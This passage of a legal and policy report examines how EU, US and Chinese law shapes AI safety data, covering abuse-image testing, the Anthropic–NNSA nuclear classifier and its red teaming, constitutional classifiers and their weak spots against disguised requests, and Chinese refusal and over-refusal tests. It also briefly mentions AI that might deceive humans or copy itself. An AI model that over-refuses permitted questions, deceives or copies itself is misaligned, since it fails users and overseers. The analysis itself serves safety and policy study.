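The words "built specifically" should protect the developer of an ordinary image generator, much as the wording of the British offence does. But the developer's testers would still generate and possess images, and the IWF's summary includes no exemption for them.

The 2011 directive leaves room for a defence for authorised testers. It requires member states to punish acts committed "without right", and its preamble explains that this phrase allows them to provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. If the new directive keeps the phrase, Germany could create a defence for testers without breaching EU law. But it would not have to, and a defence in Germany would not protect the same company's testers in France.

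### Scanning private messages

The EU has also limited the scanning of private messages for abuse images, which is one way companies and hotlines find new material for hash lists and classifiers. A separate privacy law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of messages between people. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let messaging and email services voluntarily scan for child abuse. It expired in April 2026, after Parliament rejected a bill to extend it.

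On 9 July Parliament took up the bill again through a rarely used procedure and voted for a narrower exemption. The exemption does not cover end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read (Euronews, 2026, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*). The compromise satisfied neither side (Stan, 2026, *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill*). The vote alone did not restore the exemption, because the member states must also accept Parliament's changes.

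A permanent law is further away. When negotiators agreed on the directive in June, the Commission asked for faster progress on a separate proposal that would oblige internet companies to detect, report and remove CSAM, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

The gap matters less for chatbots than for messaging services. A conversation with a chatbot probably doesn't count as a message between people under the ePrivacy Directive, so the Munich lab can check its users' prompts for illegal requests as long as it complies with the GDPR. But if the lab checks uploaded images against an outside hotline's hash list, fewer new images from European messaging services may reach that list.

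### The ban on AI tools that make sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned some image generators. Lawmakers added the ban through the AI half of the digital omnibus, in a year when European regulators were investigating sexualised images from Grok. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's original proposal did not include the ban. The member states and Parliament each introduced a version.

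Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that the ban covers two kinds of AI system. The first makes realistic images, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. This includes "nudifier" apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs. The second generates CSAM. Companies may not sell or supply either kind in the EU, and nobody may use them for these purposes in work that the Act covers. Providers of these systems and businesses that deploy them face different rules.

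This duty mainly concerns what AI systems output. It gives developers another reason to train safeguards against sexual images. As in Britain, developers can lawfully test those safeguards for images of adults by using photographs of people who consent.

The AI Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a system goes on the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. The Munich lab could therefore test an unreleased image generator in its own office without breaching the ban. But if the test produced a realistic image of child abuse, section 184b of the criminal code would still apply to the lab's staff.

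## United States nuclear secrecy, export controls and the Anthropic classifier

An American lab that wants its chatbot to refuse help with nuclear weapons cannot train it on the most informative examples, because the government keeps them secret. Other technical examples, such as unpublished details of uranium enrichment or military equipment, may be legal to hold but illegal to show to a foreign colleague. These laws mainly restrict sharing information, so they limit a lab less than the laws on child abuse images, which restrict possession. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear questions that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The agency gave the company a list of warning signs instead of secret information.

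### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives nuclear information its own category of secrecy, called Restricted Data. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018), which contains the Department of Energy's rules, defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of "special nuclear material" (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

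Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but the Atomic Energy Act protects Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret." Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a chatbot explaining how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources.

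The main precedent for the "born secret" doctrine is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees for a magazine article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that the science was public but argued that nobody had disclosed these concepts together, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine can bind someone who uses only public sources.

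The department's own rules are less absolute than the phrase "born secret" suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until the director of classification makes a decision, but the director cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. If a private party produced the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing and with a public notice. The Act's definition does not depend on their decision, however, so a cautious lawyer would not assume that a lab's own text stays unclassified until one of them classifies it.

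The criminal provisions depend heavily on intent. Under U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who passes on Restricted Data in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only has reason to believe the data will be used that way. Under the next section, acquiring the data is an offence only if the person intends such harm or advantage. A safety team whose model unexpectedly generated a nuclear secret would have to protect the text, but it would be in a much better legal position than a team whose image generator had produced an abuse image.

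### Export rules that apply inside the office

Three further sets of rules limit what Americans may share with foreigners. Part 810 of the Department of Energy's regulations covers help with foreign nuclear programmes. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover technology with both civilian and military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military equipment. The table draws on the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993).

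| Rules | Department | Technical information covered | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 810 | Energy | Reactors, nuclear fuel, enrichment and reprocessing | Public information; results of fundamental research |
| EAR | Commerce | Most technology that no other department controls, though only some of it needs a licence | Published information; fundamental research; university course teaching; patents |
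| ITAR | State | Technical data about military equipment | Information in the public domain; data that a government agency has approved for public release |

A company can break these rules without sending anything abroad. Under BIS's *Export*, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which the rules treat like a shipment to that person's country. Under BIS's *Release*, this includes letting the person inspect an item that reveals the technology, or discussing the technology with them. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

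The three sets of rules can classify the same employee differently. Suppose an engineer was born in Iran, became a French citizen and formally renounced his Iranian citizenship. ITAR treats a disclosure to him as an export to both Iran and France because it counts every citizenship a person has ever held, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. The EAR are based only on his most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Department of Energy generally disregards a citizenship that someone has formally renounced.

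### Experts, annotators and shared test sets

Suppose a lab in San Francisco wants experts to write 500 dangerous questions about nuclear technology, with model answers. It also wants annotators in several countries to label them, and it hopes to share the result with other labs as a test set.

The best experts are people who have worked on nuclear weapons, and they face the strictest law. The U.S. Code section *Disclosure of Restricted Data* makes it an offence for current and former government employees and contractors to knowingly give Restricted Data to someone unauthorised, even if they mean no harm. It also covers anyone who conspires to receive the data, so a lab that knowingly paid for it could be guilty too.

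Labelling is also difficult because the Department of Energy forbids people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether suspected secrets in the open literature are accurate or classified. A retired weapons designer therefore could not tell an AI lab which public documents contain real secrets, since her labels would themselves be useful to an adversary. She would be freer to write about basic physics, nuclear medicine or civilian power reactors, which the rules mostly presume to be unclassified. The lab can therefore get harmless examples that resemble dangerous ones from the best experts, but not the most harmful examples.

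Part 810 may apply to the annotators' work. A page copied from a published textbook is exempt, but the Department of Energy warns that an unpublished "interpretation or analysis" of public information may not be. An expert's model answer is that kind of analysis. If it concerns ordinary commercial reactors, the lab can send it to any of 51 destinations without advance approval, according to NNSA's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). The lab must still report the transfer. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 Generally Authorized Destination List* (2026) explains that, to be listed, a destination needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States and must raise no other security concerns. China and Russia have such agreements but are not on the list. If the answer concerns enrichment or reprocessing, the lab needs specific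 permission for every destination.

The exemptions for foreign staff do not fit an AI company well. eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* permits some transfers to foreign nationals at facilities licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would include a power station but not a software office. ITAR exempts some disclosures by universities to their full-time foreign employees. A company without either exemption may find it simplest to show sensitive examples only to Americans and permanent residents. It would then have fewer people to write and check examples in other languages, which could weaken the classifier in those languages.

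The test set may be more sensitive than any single question in it. Under the Department of Energy's rules, many pieces of unclassified information can together merit classification because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness". A good test set is carefully selected and meant to be complete. If it might contain Restricted Data, the lab must have the department review it before publication.

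The EAR do not cover published information, which creates an odd incentive. A lab may need a licence to share controlled but unclassified answers privately with a foreign partner, but might not need one after posting them publicly, even though private sharing is safer. The lab could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing only the questions, which usually reveal far less than the answers. Questions are enough to train a classifier that checks what users ask, but a classifier that checks a model's replies also needs example replies.

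### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

The partnership began with red teaming in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff tested Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a top secret environment. This let government experts ask questions they could not have asked on an ordinary computer. Anthropic and the agency have not published the results.

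After a year the two organisations began to build a safeguard. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a secrecy problem on both sides, since the NNSA could not hand over classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The NNSA instead wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team, and it also supplied example prompts.

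Anthropic's staff turned the indicators into a classifier and used the agency's examples to generate hundreds of synthetic test prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process. The government's experts could therefore correct mistakes without revealing the classified reasons behind a label.

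In preliminary testing, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that it labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as benign. Anthropic put the overall accuracy at 96.2%.

These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If a share *h* was harmful, the overall accuracy was 0.948*h* + (1 − *h*), and setting this equal to 0.962 gives *h* ≈ 0.73. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the total as more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 220 were harmful and only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12 of the harmful ones.

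Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic also refined the classifier between rounds and doesn't report a final test on a separate set of prompts, so the published rates may make the classifier look somewhat better than it is.

### The same rates over 100 million conversations

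The false-alarm rate matters so much because very few users are trying to build a nuclear weapon. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations, including 100,000 about nuclear subjects, of which 100 are harmful (these numbers are invented). At the reported detection rate, the classifier would catch 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. The table shows how many harmless ones it would also flag.

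| False-alarm rate on harmless nuclear conversations | False alarms | Harmful conversations caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 95 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 9% |
| 3.7% | 3,696 | 95 | 2.5% |

Anthropic's test is compatible with every row of the table. The table also leaves out the other 99.9 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of those, it would add 999 false alarms.

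Anthropic found false alarms when it began monitoring a percentage of real conversations with Claude. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes in a second step, where a program summarises several flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the conversations were harmless.

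A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. In the 1% row, suppose it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. About 90 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones remain, so 90% of the flags are correct. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and both may misclassify the same unusual conversation.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running, and presents this as evidence of success in real use. The evidence is encouraging but modest, because the red teamers used deliberately worrying prompts. People who disguise what they want are harder to catch, and nobody knows how many of them the classifier has missed.

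### Constitutional classifiers

The nuclear project resembles the constitutional classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built for chemical weapons content. In their method, a language model writes training examples from a list of rules, called the "constitution". The developers vary these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and then train the classifiers on them. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

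The NNSA's indicators largely served as a constitution for nuclear questions. A government agency can often describe the signs of a dangerous conversation without disclosing the secret that makes it dangerous. A list of signs is also much shorter than a training set, so officials can review every line before releasing it.

Anthropic has since changed its constitutional classifiers to examine the user's request and the model's reply together, which helps when a reply looks innocent by itself. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this "exchange" classifier cut successful attacks by more than half in tests by human attackers, but needed 50% more computing power.

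To reduce computation, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Even at the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, the system would refuse 50,000 of every 100 million requests.

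### What synthetic examples leave out

Synthetic examples are a better substitute for real data when training the nuclear classifier than when training detectors for child abuse images. Developers of those detectors have to use lawful proxies because generating such images is usually a crime. But a language model can only write examples of what it knows or what its instructions describe. If the NNSA left a sensitive warning sign off its list, Anthropic's prompts would probably not cover it, and neither would a test built from the same list. The fraud filter trained without investment scams had the same weakness.

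Synthetic prompts also tend to be clearer than real ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its test data contained clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, while real conversations were "more complex and surprising". The false alarms about the Middle East arose because the data lacked harmless conversations that resembled harmful ones. No secrecy law had kept such examples from the company, which had used synthetic prompts partly to protect its users' privacy, so more examples of ordinary political conversation might have helped as much as any classified document.

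The NNSA could measure how much the missing secrets matter by running the classifier on classified questions in its own secure environment and telling Anthropic only what share the classifier caught. If that share were close to 94.8%, real secrets would add little to the training data. Neither organisation has reported such a test.

### Whether a model without secrets needs a classifier

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that the classifier does much. In the institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop.

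Part of this argument is strong. A lab that holds no secrets cannot lose them to a hacker, and its models cannot memorise them. Even if the law allowed Anthropic to collect real weapons information for its classifier, the dataset would be an obvious target for foreign spies. O'Brien and colleagues' work on biology also suggests that removing dangerous text before training can make a model hard to misuse, even for people who train it further.

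But a model might work out something dangerous from public information, as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson also give the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 used public sources to design a nuclear weapon on paper. They worry that AI systems that can do scientific research with tools could reconstruct secrets that were never in their training data. Khlaaf's argument is less persuasive for systems that can carry out long research tasks than it was for chatbots that mostly repeated their training data.

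A developer also cannot easily confirm that its training data contain no secrets. A leak does not automatically declassify Restricted Data, so a web crawler may collect documents that are still classified. People with clearance who recognise such documents are not allowed to point them out to the company. Only the government could search the data properly, and it would have to do so privately.

Keeping nuclear secrets out of a model matters more when its weights are open, because the developer cannot force users to run a classifier. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if someone can retrieve nuclear secrets from such a model, the weights themselves might be "born secret". If a hosted model has effective filters, that status might apply only to its outputs. No court has ruled on this theory, but it gives developers a legal reason to filter as well as a practical one. Zhang and Henderson want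 the government to publish clear thresholds and a process for evaluating models, because private talks with officials may work for a few large labs but not for smaller developers.

### China's draft export controls

Chinese developers may soon face comparable limits on what they can send abroad. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

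A collection of harmful prompts does not obviously belong to any of those kinds of technology. The controls seem more likely to apply to safety work when a company exports the tools that go with the data, such as an unpublished classifier or the method used to train it. A Chinese lab might also need permission to have a foreign partner test a restricted model on the partner's own computers, though the partner could still test it through an API.

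The commerce ministry says that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, also from October 2026, explains that companies must already register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, until a final list takes effect. A company unsure whether the list covers its classifier might publish it, register it or keep it in China.

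## China's standards for training data and refusal tests

Chinese rules limit the data AI companies can collect by requiring them to remove prohibited content from their training data. The rules also regulate output. Before launching a public chatbot, a company must write hundreds of questions that request prohibited content and show that the model refuses to answer them. The American, British and European laws described so far at most permit a developer to build such a set of questions.

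### The Interim Measures

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies, including the police ministry. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a university or company that develops a model without offering it to that public.

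Article 4 prohibits services from generating content that incites subversion of state power, endangers national security, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent or obscene, among other things. Article 7 requires companies to train on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. If a company discovers that its model has generated illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop the output, correct the model (for instance, by training it further), and report the matter to the authorities.

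Article 17 applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator.

The Measures do not set thresholds or describe tests. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes several standards projects meant to turn particular provisions into requirements companies can act on. According to SESEC, the benchmark for the Article 17 assessment was a technical document, TC260-003. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it in February 2024.

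TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024) told companies to assess themselves against every clause, or hire someone to do it, and to submit the assessment report when they filed. Three people had to sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. A report did not automatically fail if the company missed a clause, because the company could show that a different measure worked as well or explain how it planned to comply later.

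In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards agency issued three standards, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The main one, SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the technical document. The other two cover training data (GB/T 45652) and annotation, or labelling (GB/T 45674). The "T" means that a standard is recommended rather than mandatory. But the main standard is meant to support the filing system, so a company that ignored it would risk not getting its chatbot approved. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the main standard.

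### The 31 risks

Both the 2024 document and the 2025 standard define prohibited content by the same list of 31 risks.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" (8) | Inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; inciting separatism or undermining unity and stability; promoting terrorism or extremism; promoting ethnic hatred; promoting violence, obscenity or pornography; spreading false and harmful information; other content banned by law |
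| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health or anything else |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; disclosing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violating other people's rights (7) | Endangering physical or mental health; misusing a person's likeness; harming reputation; harming honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other violations |
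| Failing the needs of sensitive services such as medicine (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help the user |

The first 29 risks on the list count as "illegal and unhealthy information" when a company screens training data. The refusal test must cover at least the first 17, which concern core values and discrimination.

Neither child sexual abuse material nor weapons have their own entry, though child sexual abuse material would fall under obscenity. A separate paragraph in the 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could help people write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, and to be careful with AI that might deceive humans or copy itself. The 2025 standard omits that paragraph.

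### Screening a data source

The standard treats a website domain, a data supplier or an open dataset as one source. Before collecting from a source, a company must assess a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the 29 risks, the company must not collect from that source. After collecting, it must sample again, and it must not train on the data if the result is above 5%. A stricter October 2023 draft of the technical document required companies to blacklist such a source, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*.

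Suppose a company is considering two forums with a million posts each (the numbers are invented). Its reviewers read 1,000 random posts from each. They find 62 violations in Forum A's sample, or 6.2%, so the company may not collect any posts from that forum. In Forum B's sample they find 30, or 3%, so the company may collect its posts and, if the second sample gives a similar result, train on them after filtering.

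The filter must process all the data, using keywords, classifiers, human checks or a mixture. If it removes 24,000 of Forum B's 30,000 violating posts, along with 10,000 harmless ones, 966,000 posts remain, of which 6,000 (about 0.6%) still violate the rules.

Next, people read at least 4,000 random items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Keyword or classifier tools then check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. If Forum B were the company's only text, it could pass the first check with up to 160 violations among 4,000 posts, and reviewers would expect to find about 25. The tools would check 96,600 posts and could flag up to 1,932 before the data failed.

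The 5% rule is inexact because the standard sets no sample size for assessing a source. If 6% of a forum's posts violate the rules, a company that samples 1,000 posts will wrongly accept the forum about 10% of the time, and one that samples 100 will do so about 44% of the time. A company that wants to use a particular forum therefore has a reason to sample fewer posts.

The automated check has a similar flaw. The classifier must cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy, and a classifier that misses violations makes the data look cleaner. Forum B's unfiltered posts, 3% of which are violations, would fail the automated check if the classifier caught every violation. If it caught only half, it would report 1.5% and the data would pass. The data would probably pass the human check too, since a sample of 4,000 posts would contain about 120 violations, which is under that check's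 limit.

Rejecting a whole source removes its lawful posts along with the prohibited ones. Forum A's sample suggests that the company loses about 938,000 lawful posts this way. If Forum A is about modern Chinese history, many of them are probably near-misses, which discuss the same events as the prohibited posts but lawfully. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter, by contrast, judged each document separately.

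SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025) repeats the 5% limit and also requires each type of data, such as Chinese text or images, to come from several sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. This limits each type to 100 sources. An ordinary web crawl would break the rule if every website counted separately, so companies presumably count a whole crawl or a purchased dataset as one source. The collection rules in the draft, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), included neither the 5% limit nor the 1% minimum.

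Companies must also build separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language in their data. If they use foreign data, which includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, they must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of mainland data in the same training batch. The standards give no figure for this proportion.

### Keywords, questions and pass rates

A company needs four collections for its assessment. The minimum sizes are the same in the 2024 document and the 2025 standard.

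| Collection | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Update at least | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 | 200 for each core-values risk; 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly | None; used for filtering and checks |
| Questions that test content | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks; 20 for each of the other 14 | Monthly | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, on 1,000 or more questions |
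| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | Monthly | At least 95% refused, on 300 or more questions |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 20 on each of 13 topics | Monthly | At most 5% refused, on 300 or more questions |

The coverage rules account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords, 1,130 of the 2,000 content questions and 340 of the 500 questions the model should refuse. Companies can fill the rest with whatever they consider most important or easiest.

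Questions that the model should not refuse must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that declined every question about Chinese politics would therefore fail the test. The main text of the 2025 standard tells companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out prohibited content, and to answer all others.

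Suppose a company draws 300 questions from each of its two refusal banks, one with questions the model should refuse and one with questions it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first 300 and at most 15 of the second 300. The invented results below show how a company might meet both requirements.

| Version of the model | Refused, of 300 it should refuse | Refused, of 300 it should answer | Result |
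|---|---|---|---|
| First | 279 (93%) | 6 (2%) | Fails by answering prohibited questions |
| After training on refusals | 294 (98%) | 27 (9%) | Fails by refusing permitted questions |
| After adding permitted questions with answers | 288 (96%) | 12 (4%) | Passes |

The second version over-refuses because its extra training data contained only refusals, as in Xue and colleagues' experiments. The two-sided test forces a company to notice and correct this. The design is sensible, and developers elsewhere test for over-refusal voluntarily.

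But the 13 required topics leave out biology, chemistry and computer security, where over-refusal is a known problem. A Chinese chatbot could refuse every harmless question about pesticides and still pass if it answered questions on the required topics, such as Chinese history.

A company also writes its own questions. To test whether its model will discuss Chinese history, it could ask about the Cultural Revolution or the date of the first Ming emperor's coronation, and either question would count. The standard sets no minimum number of disguised requests in the bank of questions that the model should refuse, so a company might pass with blunt requests that any trained model would recognise. The published pass rates are therefore comparable between companies only if the regulator also checks the questions.

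The rules can require specialised models to over-refuse. The maker of a medical chatbot may leave irrelevant topics, such as Chinese history, out of the bank of questions that the model should answer, but must then include those topics in the bank of questions that it should refuse. As a result, the chatbot is supposed to decline even a harmless question about a dynasty.

The content test is more lenient than the refusal test, since up to 100 of 1,000 answers can contain one of the 31 risks and the model still passes. It is also harder to pass with a filter, because both texts define "model-generated content" as the model's direct output before any other processing. A company therefore has to train the model itself and cannot rely on a classifier that blocks bad answers before they reach the user. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets that training, which may help explain why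 researchers have measured refusals of political questions in Chinese models outside China.

### What changed in 2025

Most of the numbers stayed the same. The larger changes concern which rules are compulsory.

| Subject | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| The list of 31 risks | Binding appendix | Appendix "for reference" |
| Sampling methods and refusal rates | Main text | Appendix "for reference" |
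| Sizes of the four collections | Main text, as recommendations | Appendix "for reference" |
| Annotation rules for all 31 risks | Required | Recommended |
| Checks on training data | Samples drawn from all data together | Separate samples for text, images, audio and video |
| Test questions | No rule on languages | Must cover every language and type of output the service supports |
| Information blocked under Chinese law | Companies must not train on it | No such rule |
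| Building on another company's model | The model must already be on file with the regulator | No such rule |
| Users who keep entering prohibited content | Suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets and publishes its own limit |
| Models that run on a user's device | No specific rules | Must have a keyword filter and update it when the device is online |

The main text of the 2025 standard keeps the 5% limit on sources, the 90% pass rate for content, and the general duty to refuse extreme questions. The training-data standard also has the 96% and 98% pass rates for data in its main text. The rules are therefore softer mainly on refusals, where a company could in principle use a different test from the one in the appendix. But few companies would risk a delayed launch to find out whether the regulator would accept a different test.

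Dropping the rule on blocked information might let companies train on more foreign data. Under the 2024 document, a company could not train on a foreign encyclopedia that China blocks, however little of its content was prohibited. Under the 2025 standard, the encyclopedia would face the same test as any other source, which is whether more than 5% of its content is prohibited. Other laws may still prevent a company from downloading it, and the Interim Measures still require lawful sources.

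### A required collection of prohibited requests

A company that follows the appendix will have at least 2,500 questions that test for prohibited content: 2,000 for the content test and 500 that its model should refuse. It must add to or revise these questions every month. Companies also produce data through safety annotation, in which people write or check examples that teach the model to respond safely. SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) recommends at least 200 such examples for each of the 31 main risks, or 6,200 in total. It also recommends that safety examples make up at least 3% of all annotated data. A company with a million annotated examples would need 30,000 safety examples to meet this recommendation.

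The main standard suggests using this material for training as well as testing. One measure it proposes is another bank of questions known to make the company's own model misbehave, which the company would use to improve the model before testing it again. This is ordinary red teaming, and it should produce better training data than a fixed list because the questions are based on the model's actual weaknesses. However, the standard includes no instruction to keep these questions separate from the ones in the official assessment. If a company trains on its test questions, its score will overstate how well the model handles new ones.

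A Chinese developer has to remove incitement to subversion from the billions of words used to train its model to write, and then pay people to write requests for such material. The two rules don't conflict, because they apply at different stages of training. But together they could produce a model trained on very little text about a forbidden subject, and much of that text may be questions paired with refusals.

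### How annotators handle the material

The annotation standard distinguishes functional data, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety data. If a check finds any prohibited content in a batch of functional data, the company must discard the batch. Safety data may contain prohibited requests because it is meant to show the model how to respond to them.

In one example from the standard, a user asks for help downloading pirated software. In the approved reply, the model declines, explains that piracy is illegal in China and suggests free alternatives. For preference training, in which a model learns from a better and a worse answer to the same question, the standard also includes a bad reply, which praises piracy for saving money and introduces a list of download addresses. In another pair, about a perpetual motion machine, the good reply explains why physics rules one out, while the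 bad reply gives design steps and wishes the user luck.

These examples settle a question that American law leaves open for images: a Chinese annotator may write a harmful answer as a counterexample. The standard forbids risky content in approved replies but not in the bad ones. It surrounds the work with controls:

- Annotators must complete safety training and pass an exam, which includes the relevant laws and the ability to recognise risks.
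- The person who writes an example may not also review it, and a reviewer must approve every safety example.
- If more than 5% of the safety examples in a batch fail the check, the company must discard the batch.
- The annotation platform must log what users do. If annotators work in one place, the company must restrict access to the area.
- Annotators who leave, or who lose their qualification, must lose access to the data at the same time.

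The standard also recommends storing safety data separately from other data, but does not require it.

The training-data standard is hard to reconcile with this. It defines fine-tuning data as all data used to train a model after pretraining, and requires companies to filter out all known risky content. A literal reading would prohibit the piracy counterexample. The drafters presumably meant this rule for ordinary fine-tuning data and the annotation standard for safety examples, but neither standard specifies which one prevails.

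Companies must also promptly delete the "intermediate or temporary" data they create when filtering fine-tuning data. If this includes the rejected items, a company must throw away real examples that could help train its classifier. It could perhaps avoid this by moving them into its safety dataset first.

Real examples are hard to get in other ways too. A lab in Beijing that wanted the same 10,000 extremist posts as the Munich lab could not collect anything from the forums with the most such posts, because those forums would exceed the 5% limit and the rule has no exception for classifiers. The lab could use prohibited requests from its own chatbot's users, but it would need a record that each user authorised this, and users must be able to opt out within about four clicks. Most companies will therefore rely heavily on examples written by staff or by another model, with the weaknesses of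 synthetic data that Anthropic found in its nuclear classifier.

None of the standards exempts anyone from criminal law. Article 120-6 of China's Criminal Law punishes the illegal possession of material that promotes terrorism or extremism, in serious cases with up to three years in prison. A company could argue that holding examples for a test prescribed by the state is not illegal possession. Its argument would be stronger than that of an American developer with an abuse image, because a research institute of the police ministry and an AI security centre of the Beijing police both helped draft the annotation standard. Their involvement offers some reassurance but does not create a safe harbor. That reassurance is weakest for images and video, because a successful test produces the prohibited material itself and the standards do not describe how to store or destroy it.

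### Filings and enforcement

By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the CAC, up from 302 three months earlier. An app that only calls a model already on file can go through a shorter registration with the local regulator. These filings show that companies can meet the requirements, or at least satisfy the officials who apply them. It is hard to judge from the total how strict the tests are, because the CAC publishes the names of approved services but not their scores or the number that failed.

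In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first phase targeted services that had not filed, as well as companies' data and filters. The violations it named included using illegally obtained or false training data, failing to regularly find and remove unlawful material, and having content review and detection of users' intentions that were too weak for the size of the service. Companies with these faults had to change their data sources or strengthen their filters.

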